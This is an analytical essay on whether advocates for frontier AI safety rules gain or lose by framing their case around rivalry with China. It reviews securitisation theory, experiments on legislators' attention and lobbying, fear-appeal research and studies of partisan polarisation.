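# Invoking China to move legislators on AI risk: does it work, and what does it cost?

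## The China argument, and the terms needed to judge it

In Washington and American state capitals, people who want governments to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often make their case by talking about China. Suppose an advocate has ten minutes to persuade a member of the House of Representatives to vote for a bill that would make companies test their most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. The member knows AI as the chatbot his staff use and the data centre his constituents complain about, but he has sat through years of hearings on China that covered espionage, trade and Taiwan. The advocate can spend her time explaining how a trained system might come to act against its makers' wishes, or she can start with China, which already worries him.

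An advocate who starts with China is making the China argument, an appeal for or against an AI policy that rests on China as a threat. Her real subject is frontier AI risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the most prominent threats as AI-aided cyberattacks, AI-aided biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems. Loss of control is the hardest of these to explain in ten minutes, because it involves no enemy and can cause harm that nobody intended.

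Advocates are people and groups who seek government action to reduce AI risk. One is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its one-sentence statement of 2023 listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another is Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, she called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

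Opponents of regulation are the companies and groups that resist such action. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race story, gives several examples, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a website against a California bill on safety testing. The AI industry is divided, though. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pressed for tighter export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to named countries. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tighter controls.

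China, as Kuntz (2024) observed in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, is the rare issue on which both parties in Congress agree, and politicians in both are wary of being called "soft on China". In January 2023 the House set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. An advocate who names China can therefore use terms that legislators already use, and has a committee to take the issue to. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, have written that officials in Washington constantly ask them who is winning the AI race.

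The technique has already met with suspicion. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". All of this is testimony about how Washington works, and some of it comes from people who have taken a side. Sacks is a critic of the race story, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risk.

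Legislators who know nothing about AI are also becoming rarer. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members. But a member can know that his voters dislike data centres and still have no idea how an AI system could escape its makers' control, so the advocate's problem remains.

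### Frames and securitisation

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features, causes and remedies stand out over others. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with the right hardware run a copy. An advocate might warn that a lone extremist could strip out the safeguards, or that the Chinese army could download the file the same afternoon. A legislator worried about the extremist will want tests that apply to every dangerous model, whereas one worried about the Chinese army may accept an equally dangerous model as long as it stays in American hands.

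Securitisation is a stronger move. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in a 1998 book on international security, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise its parts. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a referent object, the theory's term for something people value, usually the nation but sometimes humanity. If the audience accepts this claim, it also accepts exceptional measures, steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. An issue counts as securitised only when the speaker has persuaded the people whose acceptance was needed, so a speech alone is only an attempt at securitisation.

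The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, made such an attempt in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, formerly of the Pentagon. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told the country's political leaders that American prosperity, security and welfare were under threat. They recommended $40 billion for federal AI research, called the sum a modest down payment, and envisioned hundreds of billions in the years after. They also asked for the usual objections to be put aside, writing that this was not "a time for abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending".

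That is a mild exception, since Congress votes on budgets every year. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, went further and recommended speeding up the development of AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

Advocates may not need securitisation to win modest rules on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers above a certain threshold report on their training and test results, required nothing that drug and aircraft makers do not already do. In their view, only a much heavier regime, in which a government registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability, would probably require securitisation first. If they are right, an advocate who wants reporting rules or safety tests can ask for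 them as ordinary regulation, and may not need to take on the risks of naming an enemy.

They also coded 25 texts by American officials, technical experts and news media to show how the two kinds of talk differ. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the coded passages and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission, which they date to 2019, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and they counted 696 references to China in it. But the commission's whole brief was national security, so the contrast cannot show that naming China led it to say less about regulation.

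### Race, security and shared danger

An advocate who decides to bring up China must also choose what to say about it, and different arguments support different laws.

The race version of the argument is that the United States must build the most advanced AI before China does. In the ten-minute meeting, it might sound like "If we slow down, Beijing gets there first." Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Legislators now make the argument unprompted. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Congressman Babin (2026) presented AI as a race that depends on smart policy and "not government control". In *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, Quaggin (2026) reported on officials who cast it as a contest between an American superhero and a Chinese supervillain.

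The race version of the argument is less clear about policy than it sounds. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that two House members used it in January 2026 to support different policies: Andy Barr, a Republican, wanted more coal production to power data centres, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China. In November, two senior House Republicans cited China's growing dominance when they asked President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

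People in Washington have meant different things by winning the AI race, so a legislator can agree that America must win without having decided which policies to support. According to Transformer, influential people in Washington under Biden believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, which made it urgent to slow China down. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell that technology abroad.

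The security version is that China could steal, buy or misuse advanced AI, so models and chips must be guarded. An advocate might say, "If Chinese spies can copy the model, we built it for them." This version comes closer to what many advocates want, because security that keeps out a foreign intelligence service also keeps out other thieves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue, for example, that a rule making leading companies protect their model weights from China could also keep dangerous capabilities from malicious non-state groups. But such a rule does nothing to stop a company that guards its model well from losing control of it.

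Speakers often mix the two. In early 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make certain chips verify their own location. The bill is meant to prevent smuggling, which makes it a clear case of guarding, but the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described it as "winning the AI arms race". The practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether the proposed remedy would make American developers go faster or make them secure their technology.

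The shared-danger frame is the claim that uncontrolled AI threatens the United States and China alike, whoever builds it: "An AI that nobody can control is as dangerous to Beijing as it is to us." Strictly, this is an alternative to the China argument, since China appears in it as a fellow victim and a possible partner. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety belongs here because it describes a threat to humanity. So do the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, though these are worded more as calls to manage a risk than as warnings of an emergency.

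According to Buzan and Wæver, claims of this sort have trouble catching on because states make more durable objects of protection than humanity does. A possible reason is that a state has a clearly defined "other" to set itself against. The advocate has the same problem, because framing the risk as a threat to humanity describes her worry most accurately but leaves out the enemy that would make it easy to grasp.

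People switch between frames. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, by then chief AI officer at Meta, he published an essay about the risk of humanity losing control of superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent switched frames within ten days. On 10 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a new dialogue with China as a guard against shared risks, including an exchange of methods for testing models before release. On 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their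 lead.

### From the first hearing to late 2026

- November 2016: Senator Ted Cruz, opening the first congressional hearing solely on AI, warned that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and others could have implications for national security, in the text given by the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.
- July 2017: China's State Council released a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 while keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
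- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its final report, which, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.
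- July 2025: The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race", as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reported, with less regulation among its aims.
- September 2026: Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
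- November 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in major military decisions that involve AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.
- By 1 December 2026: The leaders of both parties in the House had voiced support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues reported.

### Four questions

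Whether the advocate should mention China in her ten minutes depends on four questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The argument wins attention if an advocate who uses it gets more hearings, sponsors and staff time than she would have gotten with a plain account of the risk. Nods in a meeting are weak evidence, because a legislator can nod without committing to anything.

The China argument may convince a legislator that the threat is serious without leading to the policy the advocate wants. The legislator may decide to build more power plants, for example, which does nothing to advance the safety tests she is asking for.

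Opponents of regulation may be able to use the China argument better than the advocate who raises it. If legislators accept her premise that America is in a race, any rule that slows an American company looks like help for China.

Invoking China could also make a race more likely through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

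## Does the rivalry with China get legislators' attention?

In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff emailed every state legislator in the United States about AI policy and counted who responded. They found that emails containing a story got legislators to engage, but that a story about competition with China did no better than one about a wrongful arrest (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

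### The email experiment

The researchers worked with an AI think tank to send each of about 7,300 legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Every email invited recipients to a webinar for state legislators that December. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information and a fact sheet, and the rest, which served as the control, described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one framed around technological competition and the other around ethics.

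In their summary of the work, Schiff and Schiff give an example story for each frame. The competition story was about the growing contest between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

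Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat these as equally effective, which surprised them because AI is a technical subject and governments work hard to get experts in front of lawmakers. The choice of frame made no detectable difference for legislators of either party.

Suppose an advocate had sent out only the China story. She would have seen more clicks than a bland email gets, and she might well have put this down to China. But the arrest story did as well, so the likelier explanation is that she had given people something worth reading. (Part of the gain may be more mundane still, since a story is a more inviting thing to click on than an organisation's home page.)

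These percentages are relative, so the number of additional offices that responded depends on how many responded to the control email. For illustration only, suppose each of the three types of email went to about 2,430 offices. If 10% of the control group responded, that would be 243 offices, compared with 311 for expert information and 326 for a story. If only 2% of the control group responded, the numbers would be 49, 62 and 65, and a story would have drawn responses from just 16 more offices than the control email.

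The experiment found no difference between the China and ethics frames, but it may have been too small to detect one. How large a difference it could have missed depends on the response rate. If about 10% of offices responded and half of all offices got each frame, ordinary sampling error could hide a gap of around 1.4 percentage points, which is a seventh of the response rate. If about 2% responded, it could hide a gap of around a third of the response rate. So naming China could have drawn modestly more or fewer responses than ethics without the experiment detecting it. In either case, the researchers would have seen the effect if naming China had doubled the response.

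A more important gap in the design is that all six emails used one frame or the other, so the experiment compared competition with ethics but never compared either with a plain account of AI. The advocate from the ten-minute meeting wants to know whether she will get further by starting with China than by explaining the risk in its own terms. She can learn from the results that ethics works as well as China as an opening, but not whether either works better than a plain explanation.

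Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, regardless of what the email said, and so did states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. It is hard to say what this implies for Congress, because it has far more staff than a typical statehouse, which suggests a higher response, but has also spent years holding hearings on AI, which suggests a lower one. Schiff and Schiff also did not assign these traits at random, so something else about the states may explain the difference.

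Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* reports a similar experiment on Danish politicians. It compared four kinds of information that might draw their attention: public concern about a problem, attention from rival parties, news stories, and statistics. According to a summary on a teaching site, PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, the researchers emailed more than 6,000 candidates an invitation to read a tailored report, and statistics and public opinion drew the most interest. The experiment was not about AI or framing, but it suggests that a good poll or a striking number can also get a politician to open an email, without any mention of a foreign rival.

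### From statehouses in 2021 to Congress in 2026

The obvious limit of the American experiment is that a click takes almost no effort. A curious aide can click on a link about China, read half a page and never mention it to the legislator. For an advocate who wants a hearing or a sponsor for her bill, that is little more progress than a nod in a meeting.

State legislators also have less reason than members of Congress to care about China. They don't vote on export controls, and they have no select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The argument may therefore work better in Congress than the experiment suggests. But members of Congress may also hear about China so often that one more mention has no effect. We can't tell from the experiment which is true.

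The timing also matters, because the emails went out in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A think tank's email about AI may have been the first that an office had ever received. By late 2026, such an email competed for attention with everything else legislators had heard about AI, including from their own voters.

For advocates worried about frontier AI risk, the largest problem with the experiment is that neither story was about AI escaping human control. The China story was about competition, and the ethics story was about a named man and a mistake that had already happened. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether mentioning China helps to explain the danger of losing control of AI or draws attention away from it.

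Legislators have tried to combine the rivalry with China and AI risk. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, played his colleagues a clip from *The Matrix*. According to the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025), he said the clip showed the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had broken loose from human control, and he called the army a form of AGI. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and that the "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress".

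A senior member of Congress had used a film that everyone in the room knew to describe loss of control at a public hearing, which might delight an advocate. But halfway through his remarks, the danger changed from machines that nobody controls, as in the film, to machines that China dominates. The natural remedy for that second danger is for the United States to dominate them first. A member who remembered only the second half would leave with the race version of the China argument and no particular reason to test American models.

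An experiment closer to the advocate's problem would not be hard to design. Researchers could offer congressional offices the same briefing on safety tests for AI models, opening with China for some, loss of control for others and nothing special for the rest. They could then count who took the briefing and ask a few weeks later what people remembered. Recent research on legislatures has addressed other questions. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a study of South Korea's National Assembly that he and two colleagues presented in April 2025. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of policies whose features vary at random. This is a good way to learn which rules legislators prefer, but it doesn't test which opening line gets them to listen.

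### The same facts from a lobbyist and from a staffer

A legislator may listen to the opening line and still do nothing. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments between March 2016 and March 2018, using real lobbyists and real legislation in two state legislatures. A lobbyist's expertise had no detectable effect on legislators' positions in any of the four.

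One of these experiments is much like the advocate's ten-minute meeting. It covered 81 of the 99 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills meant to help veterans. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature. He led a group that raised money for veterans and interviewed state legislators on his public access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in their own offices, and briefed each on four of the bills. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus met 25 of the 29 members in a different group and gave them the same information. The researchers then checked which legislators cosponsored the bills.

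The veteran's briefings made no detectable difference, but the staffer's raised support by 4 percentage points. (The raw gap was more than 10 points, but Camp and colleagues adjusted for the fact that the staffer had, by chance, been assigned a disproportionate share of the briefings on two bills that were popular anyway.) In a similar experiment a year earlier, policy information from the same staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, in a legislature where the average veterans' bill attracted nearly 10% of members. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer, one of the researchers, describes holding a round of such briefings himself on behalf of a caucus. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random from 16.

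The other three experiments were about public money for colleges and students, in a Northern state with a well-staffed legislature that sits all year. In the first, a private college's lobbyist emailed legislators a one-page research sheet and asked them to tweet their support. The next year he tried again and also sent the sheet by post. Legislators who got the sheet in both years backed the programmes 1.2% of the time, against 2.4% for those who never got it, but so few legislators tweeted that the difference means little. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed forecasts of the economic benefits, and no legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received his email.

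Camp and colleagues think that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outsiders, even likeable and well-connected ones. Legislators know that a lobbyist wants something. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions, but only when they took the legislators' staff to dinner. Meeting the same staff in the capitol building had no effect.

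None of this research was about AI or China, and it may not apply to them. The bills were already written, and in the college experiments they were on their way to the floor. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding which problems to take up and what a bill should contain. Advocates do much of their work on frontier AI risk at that stage. Tweets are also an odd measure of support, although the college's lobbyist said he would have counted them as a big win.

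Expert information increased clicks by 28% when Schiff and Schiff emailed it to legislators, but it didn't change any legislator's public position when lobbyists delivered it. The advocate is in much the same position as the veteran. Talking about China may get her more of the member's attention, but it doesn't change who she is or what she wants from him. The Southern experiment suggests that he would be more likely to act on the same case for testing AI models if it came from his own staff or the staff of a committee he trusts.

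The early history of state AI laws gives this some support. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022, and found that deference to nonpartisan experts, especially academics, had helped keep support bipartisan. They also surveyed state legislators as a follow-up to the email experiment and asked, among other things, how they would weigh AI ethics and human rights against innovation and global AI leadership. They emailed 7,355 legislators and got answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. That rate is normal for surveys of this kind, but it suggests that few legislators will give an outsider even a few minutes on AI.

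### How Congress came to talk about China

Competition with China was not always the usual way to talk about AI in Congress. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) sorted 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2019 by three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition. Competition chiefly meant the threat of losing the AI contest to China.

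| Frame | Tweets by members of Congress | Share of their AI tweets | Share of the public's AI tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | 28% | 19% |
| Ethics | 413 | 28% | 5% |
| Competition | 187 | 13% | 4% |

When they tweeted about AI, members of Congress were about three times as likely as the public to mention competition, but they mentioned ethics more than twice as often as competition. At least on Twitter, legislators in those years were willing to talk about AI without a foreign rival to prompt them. Tweeting takes little effort, though, and a member who tweets about fairness may spend his working day on defence contracts.

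Schiff also checked whether the public's tweets predicted what Congress tweeted about later. Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, but not when the public tweeted more about its ethics. He cautions that his methods can only hint at cause and effect.

The government's own plans are more discouraging for anyone who thinks that attention is enough. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. They mentioned ethics strikingly often. Yet the events and statistics cited to show why AI mattered were overwhelmingly about the economy and competition between countries, and so were most of the remedies: more research funding, responses to military uses of AI, better access to data, and more skilled workers. Even when ethical concerns led to a proposal, officials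 often justified it on commercial grounds. For example, they wanted trustworthy AI so that consumers would adopt more of it.

This complicates the email experiment's finding that the two frames did equally well. An ethics story and a China story may draw equally many clicks, but the China story may be more likely to lead to funding because institutions already exist to act on it. Schiff suggests that ethics lost out partly because officials lacked workable technical fixes for some ethical problems, and because remedies for others, such as inequality, went against prevailing American values. He also thought that people who could turn ethical worries into concrete proposals might find a willing audience. A requirement to test AI models before release is a concrete proposal, so its advocates may be better placed than people who were asking for fairness in general.

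An advocate who takes AI to people who work on China is doing what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", attaching a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favourable politics. In its early years, AI had no committee, no settled coalitions and no agreed definition of the problem, so a policy entrepreneur could present it as an insurance pricing issue in one state and a hiring issue in another. National security is an attractive choice because, as Kuntz observed, both parties fear China. The drawback is that each policy area has its own preferred remedies.

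R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), whose author had testified at three hearings on AI, concluded that the race with China was "now the dominant congressional concern". R Street is a think tank that favours a federal law to block state rules on AI, so it has an interest in Congress seeing AI as a race with China. But the hearings support its conclusion. In January 2026, for example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held one called "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party".

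The opening remarks at that hearing show that the rivalry can get legislators to study AI without persuading them to slow it down. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Brian Mast said that his committee had "worked hard to get smart on all things AI", by which he meant the AI stack, the layers of technology that AI depends on. Fear of China had apparently given legislators a reason to study the subject. Mast had also learned that AI can be used to improve other AI, an idea that matters a great deal to people who worry about loss of control. To them, it is a reason to slow down and check, since a system that speeds up its own development could outrun the people supervising it. Mast drew the opposite lesson, saying that because of this feedback, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead".

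### The word China, and how often members hear it

In June 2026, Mast and Senator Jim Banks noted that their bills to keep American AI chips out of China had broad support from both parties, but that neither had become law (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). If Samm Sacks's remark about attaching the word China to anything were literally true, both should have passed easily. Most bills fail, so two slow ones do not refute her, and by December the leaders of both parties in the House were backing chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. But the delay suggests that she was describing how to get attention in Washington more than how to get a law passed.

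Mast explained the delay by calling Congress an "old dog" that doesn't like new tricks. He also said too few members understand AI, and "if they can't comprehend it, they can't comprehend the threats". This was almost ten years after Ted Cruz had warned about China at the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. In that time the China argument had helped put AI on many agendas, but if Mast is right, most members had learned little from it about how AI works. A member can worry about China having AI without understanding the technology, so an advocate would still have to explain loss of control from the beginning.

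Some members have also begun to tire of the argument. At a House Ways and Means subcommittee hearing in January 2026, Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, called the line about winning the AI race with China "commonplace." Roll Call reported that he worried members kept repeating it without any strategies to go with it. Later that month Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country was in an AI arms race with China while his committee worked on a bill about refineries for critical minerals.

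Moore is one member, and his complaint is ambiguous. He may have meant that the line no longer worked on him, or he may have accepted it so fully that he wanted to move on to what should be done. In the second case, an advocate with a specific bill would have something to offer him. Either way, an advocate who opened with that line would be using the same one as people who want faster permits for refineries and more coal for data centres, and he would have good reason to expect another request of that kind.

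## What fear of a foreign rival does to public opinion and party division

A legislator who likes an advocate's bill to require safety tests still has to think about his next campaign, when an opponent may accuse him of holding back American companies while China pulled ahead. His vote may depend on how many of his voters he thinks would believe that, and he can only guess at the number. Talk of China can therefore help or hurt the bill by changing what voters want, or just by changing what he thinks they want.

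### How a fear appeal works

A warning about China is a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat and, usually, a way to avert it. Researchers have studied fear appeals mostly in health campaigns, often with a model by the communication scholar Kim Witte. In this model, summarised in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, people who hear a warning judge both the threat and their chances of doing something about it.

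A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung considers how bad the disease would be (its severity) and how likely he is to get it (his vulnerability). If either seems low, he ignores the photograph. If both seem high, he gets frightened, and what he does next depends on whether he thinks that quitting would protect him and that he could manage it. If he believes both, he deals with the danger by quitting. Otherwise, he may deal with the fear instead, for instance by deciding that doctors exaggerate. Witte calls these two responses danger control and fear control, terms that *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* also uses.

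There is a good deal of evidence that fear can persuade. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of pro-vaccination messages, cites two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. Witte and Allen found that frightening messages could change behaviour, at least when people believed they could avert the threat. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially under certain conditions. But researchers still disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some critics hold that fear appeals make people defensive, and Kok and colleagues concluded that such appeals work only in very rare cases. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* says that fear appeals work overall but may backfire on people who feel unable to follow the advice.

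Fear also seems to change minds more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals had stronger effects on how people processed information and on their attitudes than on what they intended to do. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

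Frightening people may also make them afraid of something the speaker didn't intend. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to make the risks of disease vivid. The parents became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

### What China adds to a warning about AI

Witte's model helps explain why an advocate finds loss of control so hard to sell. The member may accept that it would be terrible, but he has trouble picturing how it would reach his district, so his sense of vulnerability is low. If she frightens him, he will look at her remedy, the testing bill. He can vote for it, but he may doubt that it would work: "What good is that if the Chinese don't test theirs?" If she has no answer, he is afraid and has nothing useful to do. According to the model, people in this position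 start to decide that the threat is exaggerated.

Naming China solves the first half of this problem. The member already considers China a serious threat, and many of his voters think it is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure.

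A warning about China also implies a remedy, which is to develop AI faster. Congress knows how to help with that by funding research, speeding up permits and leaving companies alone. So the warning can meet every condition in Witte's model and still leave a member of Congress opposed to safety tests.

Under the security version of the argument, a legislator can do something else, such as guard model weights or keep chips out of China. An advocate who uses this version would be wise to name her remedy along with the threat, because a legislator who first hears only the threat will probably choose the remedy he has heard most often.

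All of this is deduced from a theory of health campaigns, and politics differs from health in at least one important way. Smokers can act on their fear by quitting, but voters who are afraid of Chinese AI can't build a data centre or inspect a model. They can only support politicians who promise to act, so their belief in the remedy depends on how much they trust those politicians.

Some evidence suggests that people who fear AI don't always want less of it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, ranging from helping officers with decisions to killing without human control. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to support these uses less, but those people supported them more. The researchers suggest that some of them may see military AI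 as a strategic necessity. The survey can't show that fear caused the support, and it asked about military uses, not commercial models. Still, an advocate who frightens people about AI shouldn't assume that they will want to slow it down.

### Does an outside enemy unite the parties?

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found little support for the idea, put forward by the columnist David Brooks in 2019, that Americans would unite once they saw that they faced a dangerous foreign foe. The paper tested this idea against a century of speeches in Congress, six decades of polls and an experiment. The finding matters for AI safety bills because they usually need votes from both parties, and an advocate may hope that a common enemy will bring the parties together.

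For the speeches, she collected what members of Congress had said about countries that at some point set off a security crisis for the United States, and measured how partisan the language was. In earlier decades, members talked about a country in less partisan terms during a crisis with it. That pattern has since disappeared.

Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to compare how Republicans and Democrats rated the president. During a crisis the gap between them shrank by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations, which is small. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and she could no longer distinguish the rest from zero. The level of polarisation in Congress explained far more of the gap than foreign threats did. Even the unity after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was brief. Within two years, both the gap in presidential approval and the partisanship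 of speeches about foreign adversaries had reached their highest levels yet.

In June 2019, Myrick ran a survey experiment with 2,500 American adults. Of these, 80% read a short summary of real intelligence findings about China, and the other 20% read nothing. The summary warned of China's growing military, its spying and its ability to disrupt American power grids. Some versions attributed the findings to nonpartisan experts, and others to the Trump administration, with a picture of Trump. Half of the summaries also described a coming ideological battle over democracy and human rights.

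When the warning came from experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether China was a threat was about a third as large as it was among people who had read nothing. When the same warning came from Trump, the gap was six times as large as with the experts, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats' views didn't change. The gap over whether using military force against China would be acceptable also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage points.

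Even the experts brought the parties together only on the threat, not on whether to use force. This resembles the AI debate in Congress, where Andy Barr and Gregory Meeks agreed about the race with China but not about what to do.

The warnings also didn't make people think better of the other party. People who had read nothing rated their own party about 53 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale. The warnings narrowed this gap by one to three points, which was too little to rule out chance, and the language about democracy and human rights didn't help.

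### The same warning from Biden and from Trump

Four years later, Yeung and Xu ran a similar experiment in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States* and added a warning from President Biden. Myrick had tested only one president, a Republican. Voters tend to expect Democrats to be softer on foreign rivals, so Republicans might have found a Democrat's warning more believable.

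In September 2023, Yeung and Xu randomly assigned people to read a warning about China from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, or to read nothing. The warning drew on real intelligence reports and said China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies. They then asked how much people supported four policies: more military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. Their main analysis covered 3,335 Democrats and Republicans.

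The warnings raised support for all four policies in both parties, whichever of the three messengers issued them. All 24 estimates were positive, though some were small. Biden's warning narrowed the gap between the parties on scientific exchange, because it moved Democrats more than Republicans. The effect of Trump's warning on views of military spending hinted at Myrick's result, but too weakly to count as a finding. One strong Democrat wrote of the Trump version, "I do find this report credible".

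Yeung and Xu think their results differ from Myrick's because Americans' views of China had changed. By 2023, people in both parties saw China as a bigger threat than in 2019, even if they had read no warning. Most readers therefore found the message believable and had little reason to treat it as partisan. I find this plausible, but the two experiments also asked about different policies, which may explain part of the difference.

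Yeung and Xu agree with Myrick about feelings between the parties. They found no improvement on any of four measures, including trust and willingness to have social contact with people from the other party. They cite an experiment by Schwartz and Tierney in which hostility fell, but participants in that experiment saw a much more dramatic warning and also learned that leaders of both parties agreed with it.

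None of these warnings was about AI, so the results don't establish that an advocate can safely bring up China with either party. The policies that gained support should also worry anyone who hopes that the two countries will deal with AI risk together. Readers became more supportive of helping strategic industries, which fits the race version of the argument, and of cutting scientific exchange. If an advocate wants American and Chinese researchers to share methods for testing AI, warning about China in this way would make it harder to win support for that.

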